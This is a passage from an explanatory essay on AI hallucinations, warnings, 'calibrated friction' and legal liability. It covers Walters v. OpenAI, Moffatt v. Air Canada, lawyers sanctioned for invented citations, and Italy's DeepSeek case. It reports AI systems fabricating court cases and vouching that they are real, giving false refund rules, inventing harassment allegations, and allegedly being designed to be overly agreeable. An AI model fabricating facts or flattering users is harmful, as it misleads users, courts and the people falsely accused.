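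Study mode isn't on by default, and users have to select it from the Tools menu, according to *ChatGPT Edu study mode now available*, a guide from CSUN, a California university. They can also turn it off mid-conversation (Axios, *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers*, 2025), so a student who is tired of hints can get the answer immediately. There appear to be no public figures on how many people turn it on or keep it on. OpenAI launched the mode as instructions to its existing models and said it planned to train the behavior into its main models later, which could make the behavior more consistent without making it the default.

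The available results are about learning. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a randomized study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. According to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*, students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than a control group that used ordinary online resources without AI. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that only the microeconomics students gained.

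The control group had no AI, so the study can't show whether study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT. Higher exam scores also don't show that students noticed when ChatGPT was wrong. Study mode can make mistakes, and a student who follows a false hint step by step may become more convinced of a wrong answer than one who was simply given it.

Other steps that consumer products ask users to take are rarer or easier to skip. HeyGen waits for the user to confirm a storyboard, but ChatGPT goes ahead with its plans without approval, and most of the website builders that Shin and colleagues tried asked no questions. A good clarifying question about the traveler's budget or her child's interests still doesn't make her check the trains.

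### Matching the step to the risk

A product could require an extra step from the user only when a mistake is likely or would be costly. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, call this "calibrated friction". An answer with strong evidence and low stakes would appear as usual. If the evidence was weak or conflicting, or the user was about to do something important, the product might ask them to inspect a source or confirm the action. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggested in 2021 that products should use forcing only where it would probably improve the decision.

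This fits the simple model of checking. A product that followed the proposal would make the Lisbon traveler confirm the Sunday train, where a mistake has serious consequences, but not the café.

It is difficult to tell which answers are risky. Karnatak and colleagues recommend relying on signals such as whether different sources agree, rather than on the AI's stated confidence, which is often high whether or not the answer is right. But these signals don't reveal some errors, such as a mistake that the model repeats every time. The product also has to estimate the stakes, and may have no information about whether the traveler has a hotel booked at the other end of the line or doesn't mind staying the night.

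A required step can even make an error more convincing. If the traveler has to open a linked timetable before saving her itinerary, and the link goes to the weekday version, she will be surer of the 22:40 train than before. Karnatak and colleagues warn about cases like this, where people are already paying attention but to the wrong evidence. They conclude that the step has to direct people to better evidence as well as slow them down. Their case for this design is philosophical, and they don't test it on users.

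### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is lost time. In Su and colleagues' experiment, faster judging later almost exactly offset the extra time spent writing, so the two tasks together took about 45 minutes with either chatbot. But this depended on the second task being about the same studies. Someone who needed only the essay would have lost nearly five minutes.

People may also find the steps annoying. Su and colleagues found no significant increase in frustration with Engage-to-Unlock, and participants rated it about as disruptive to their writing as the ordinary chatbot. But the participants were paid and had agreed to finish the task, and the study blocked them from pasting in text from other chatbots. An ordinary user who dislikes the delay can switch to a competitor's product, so a company that adds a step when its competitors don't risks losing users, even if the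 step helps them.

People may also click through without thinking. Ghosh and colleagues' questions had no right or wrong answers, so a hurried user could choose any option and continue. Engage-to-Unlock is harder to bypass because it requires a relevant argument, but two sentences might be enough. *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes difficulty that teaches people about their work from difficulty that only teaches them to manage the system. A student who learns which two sentences unlock the writing mode has learned only to manage the system. These experiments lasted about an hour at most, so they can't show how quickly people would find such shortcuts in daily use.

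People might take a required step more seriously if they seldom see one. Karnatak and colleagues describe an assistant for policy research that at first declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time, because it had only about 50 reports to draw on. Users took the refusals as a sign that it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to understand a refusal as a judgment about the evidence. This was an observation of one product, and it concerned refusals rather than required steps.

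Required steps can also be paternalistic. A doctor who knows a drug well shouldn't have to prove it before reading a summary, and a traveler may reasonably prefer risking a bad restaurant to spending her evening checking. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose of a step and letting people opt out. But the people who rely on AI most heavily, like the designer who copied its ideas word for word, may be the first to opt out. One compromise would be to let people opt out for most requests but not for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money.

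A step that makes people reject wrong answers may also make them reject correct ones. In the results from Buçinca and colleagues, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about five when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from these figures, forcing would reduce overall accuracy if the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time. The five-point loss is uncertain, so the true threshold could be quite different. Still, the benefit of a step that applies to every answer should shrink as AI becomes more accurate.

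This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the traveler doubts a correct train time, she might take an earlier train and lose an hour of her evening, but if she believes a false one, she pays $150 for a taxi. A required step could therefore be worthwhile for the train time even if it made her slightly less accurate across the whole itinerary.

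## Whether a warning shifts responsibility to the user

A required step can drive users to a competitor, while a line of small type costs a company almost nothing. A company may also keep a warning that hardly changes behavior because the warning still informs people. Someone who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes can decide not to ask it about drug doses. The warning may also limit the company's liability, since the company can argue that the user knew the risk.

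Blanchard and colleagues think a warning gives the company only limited legal protection. Rulings have gone both ways, depending largely on what the reader already knew and whether the company could have got the answer right.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Warnings helped OpenAI win a defamation case in a Georgia state court in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Goldman, quotes the ruling at length. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. The summary falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesperson for the foundation, of embezzling its money.

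Riehl had several reasons to doubt the accusation. He knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, and he had seen OpenAI's general warnings. According to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT had also responded that it couldn't open the link he provided and had no information about the period of the complaint. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

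*Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The judge held that a reasonable user with Riehl's experience, who had received repeated warnings, would not have believed the output without trying to verify it.

The judge therefore relied on both the warnings and Riehl's own knowledge. Some of the warnings concerned the document he had asked about, which made them much more specific than the general warning under a chat window. Riehl also doubted the answer, checked it, found the error and didn't rely on it, all of which critics of one-step products say people fail to do. The ruling doesn't settle whether the general warning would be enough on its own if a newcomer believed the accusation and repeated it.

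OpenAI also won on two other grounds. The first was that Walters hadn't shown that the company was at fault. He argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up, but the judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to show "actual malice", which in American defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. The judge found none, and counted OpenAI's warnings among its efforts to prevent harm. The second ground was that Walters had suffered no actual damages, which he conceded. OpenAI would probably have won without any warnings, so the case is weak evidence of how much they protect a company.

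In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters answered the argument about warnings by comparing OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison is somewhat persuasive because the victim of a false accusation never sees the warning and can't make the reader check. Goldman notes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind are pointless.

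The ruling may also become less persuasive over time. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, argues that as people use AI for more everyday and professional decisions, it may become harder to assume that a reasonable user doesn't take its output as fact. In experiments, many people accept false answers even with a warning beside them. But a court asks what a reasonable reader would understand, which may differ from how most readers behave.

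### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline lost to a customer who did believe its chatbot. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the same site explaining that the airline did not accept such requests after the trip.

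Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount would be. An employee quoted a fare of about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying afterwards. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 in Canadian dollars for flights to Toronto and back, then applied for a partial refund. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

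To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had negligently given him false or misleading information, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

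The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal replied that Air Canada hadn't explained why the other page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

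The chatbot's answer linked directly to the correct rule, which was a good targeted cue, but this didn't shift responsibility to Moffatt. A general warning might have made a difference, but the decision doesn't mention one. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms and failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. A company that had a visible warning and submitted its terms could therefore argue that its case is different.

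The cases also differ because Air Canada sets its own refund rules and could easily have known the right answer, while OpenAI has no special knowledge of a lawsuit it isn't part of. If the railway's own chatbot told the Lisbon traveler that a train left at 22:40 on Sundays, the reasoning in *Moffatt* would support her claim for the taxi fare. If a general assistant gave her that time with a note to check it, neither case would settle who should pay, because unlike Riehl she believed the answer, but she had also received a warning.

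### Lawyers who file invented citations

Judges hold lawyers responsible for citing court decisions that an AI invented. Blanchard and colleagues describe rulings from several jurisdictions that treat the false citations as a professional failure to check sources, not as excusable errors by a tool.

In an early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over citations that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had said yes. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but reasoned that existing rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

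This reasoning makes sense because only the lawyer sees the warning. The judge and the other side see a brief that a professional has vouched for. Checking is also clearly worthwhile in the simple model. A lawyer with a legal database can find out in minutes whether a decision exists, the check is very likely to expose an invented one, and a client could lose a case if an invented decision goes unnoticed.

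Penalties vary widely. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a court in British Columbia ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit all her files after she cited invented decisions in a child custody dispute. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a fine over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

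Specialist tools don't remove the duty to check either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up sources before they answer. *Handling Hallucinations* also mentions a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill AI (2026). Blanchard and colleagues reported 1,434 for May 14, so the database grew by about five cases a day between those dates.

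These figures don't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that contain none. The growth could come from wider use of AI, greater suspicion among judges or better reporting. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, and leaves out fake citations that have nothing to do with AI.

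Most of the people in the American cases were representing themselves, according to an analysis of the database by Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted in Willison (2025). Pfefferkorn considers it a scandal that the tools have failed so many people who can't afford a lawyer. The argument for holding professionals responsible is weaker for these people, who may have no legal database and may not know that an AI can invent a court decision. The court still can't accept an invented precedent, but following a warning to "check important info" is much harder for them than for a lawyer.

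The sanctions concern the duty that a person filing a document owes to the court. A judge could enforce that duty even if the AI company was also at fault, so the sanctions don't settle what the company owes the user.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Regulators can also decide that a warning is too weak. In April 2025, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened a consumer protection case against two companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, for allegedly not telling users enough about hallucinations.

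DeepSeek already displayed the line "Generated by AI, for reference only" under the box where users type. A similar line appeared inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Both were in English, even when an Italian user wrote in Italian. The company argued that these notices were enough and that no AI provider had found a way to eliminate hallucinations.

It nevertheless offered a set of changes:

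- a permanent banner in Italian under the text box, which translates as "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies"
- a similar notice on the registration page
- a separate notice in Italian inside answers on sensitive subjects
- a full Italian translation of its terms of use, with links from the banner
- technical work to reduce hallucinations, including better filtering of training data

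The authority accepted the offer on December 16, 2025 and made it binding. It closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. If the company fails to comply, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and if it fails repeatedly, its business could be suspended for up to 30 days. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had also closed cases against the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI in return for similar commitments.

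The authority preferred the new banner because it is in the user's language, stands out and links to more detail. It also thought that the word "always" and the mention of inaccuracies made the message more effective. These are reasonable judgments about clarity, but the decision doesn't cite any test of whether the banner makes people check outputs more. ChatGPT's similar warning had no detectable effect on reliance in the experiments that used it.

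However, the authority wanted consumers to be able to make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the service. A warning can achieve that without making anyone check a particular answer. The authority also thought the notices were enough to resolve its complaint and treated the technical work as a welcome extra.

### Laws about AI labels and laws about accuracy

The Italian authority used consumer law because the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover this problem. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the Act would not have required DeepSeek to tell users about hallucinations.

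The transparency rules in Article 50 of the Act require companies to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to make AI-generated content identifiable. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that these duties took effect on August 2, 2026, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act.

Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market before August 2 had a single extension, until December 2, 2026, so the rule now applies to old and new systems.

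The Lisbon traveler doesn't learn from any of this that her itinerary may be wrong. She already knows that an AI wrote it, and a machine-readable mark won't help her find the false train time.

The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), which came close to becoming law, would have required a clear and conspicuous on-screen notice that a generative AI system's outputs "may be inaccurate". Companies would have faced a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, with each user who didn't get the notice counting as a separate violation. A service with 100,000 users in New York and no notice could therefore have owed $100 million.

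New York's legislature passed the bill almost unanimously in March 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on November 20. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she objected to a single rule for all generative AI, including tools for artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and thought the bill might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, although ChatGPT already displays such a warning. X's Grok has one in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type.

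The bill's two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. A notice would have done little about that harm, since the false allegations would have remained. One sponsor, Clyde Vanel, hopes to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027.

The bill wouldn't have required companies to tell users to check anything, and it didn't say whether displaying the notice would protect a company from lawsuits. A future version could settle that question by stating that the notice doesn't reduce any other duty. Otherwise, a company might cite its compliance with the law as evidence that it had been careful.

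### Marketing that works against the warning

Advertising can weaken a warning's effect. Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat its output as if it had been checked.

On its launch page for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI promises professional work that meets industry standards, but in its terms of service, as AEI quotes them, it tells users not to rely on output as "a sole source of truth". Both can be accurate, since a model may often produce professional work and still make mistakes. But people use the product because of the promise, and few will read the terms.

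In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. One company, DoNotPay, agreed to pay $193,000 after marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. The penalty was for an unsupported promise, so it doesn't show what would happen to a company that made a more modest claim and displayed a warning.

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and their suits may provide a larger test of this question. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that no system can be perfect and that it has built leading protections for young users. The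 suits mainly concern dangerous advice and harm to children, and no court has ruled on the allegations. If the states win, though, a company that designs its product to encourage trust may find it harder to argue that a warning told people to be careful.

### Who should do the checking

One position is that adults who have read a warning should check anything important, because only they know how much a mistake would matter to them. A traveler, for example, knows whether missing the last train would ruin her evening or whether she would be happy to stay the night. If the assistant's maker had to pay for every mistake, it might refuse to answer useful questions or charge much more for answering them. The judge in *Walters* was similarly concerned that an AI developer would face liability for any mistaken output, no matter how hard it tried to prevent errors.

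The opposing position is that a company that sells its answers as effortless shouldn't leave customers to check them. Checking a whole travel itinerary, for example, would use up much of the time the product is supposed to save. The company also knows more than the user about where its model fails. It can add a link or connect the assistant to a timetable, whereas the user can only look things up.

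The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 10,000 travelers ask an AI assistant about the same Sunday train, and each spends $3 worth of time checking the answer, for a total of $30,000. If the company could connect the assistant to the railway's timetable for $5,000, it should do so, and bear the loss if it doesn't. But if a traveler forgot to mention that her child can't manage hills, she could have prevented the problem with one sentence.

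This principle fits the decided cases fairly well. Air Canada could correct its chatbot more easily than every customer could check it, and a lawyer can look up a citation more easily than a judge can. But the principle fits general warnings badly, because they leave users to check for every kind of error, including those the company could have prevented much more easily.

The principle is hardest to apply to scattered mistakes that neither side can predict. A company can fix a known problem with Sunday timetables, but it may have no easy way to prevent a single wrong opening time among millions of answers. The traveler could look up that opening time in a minute, but she would have no reason to suspect it was wrong.
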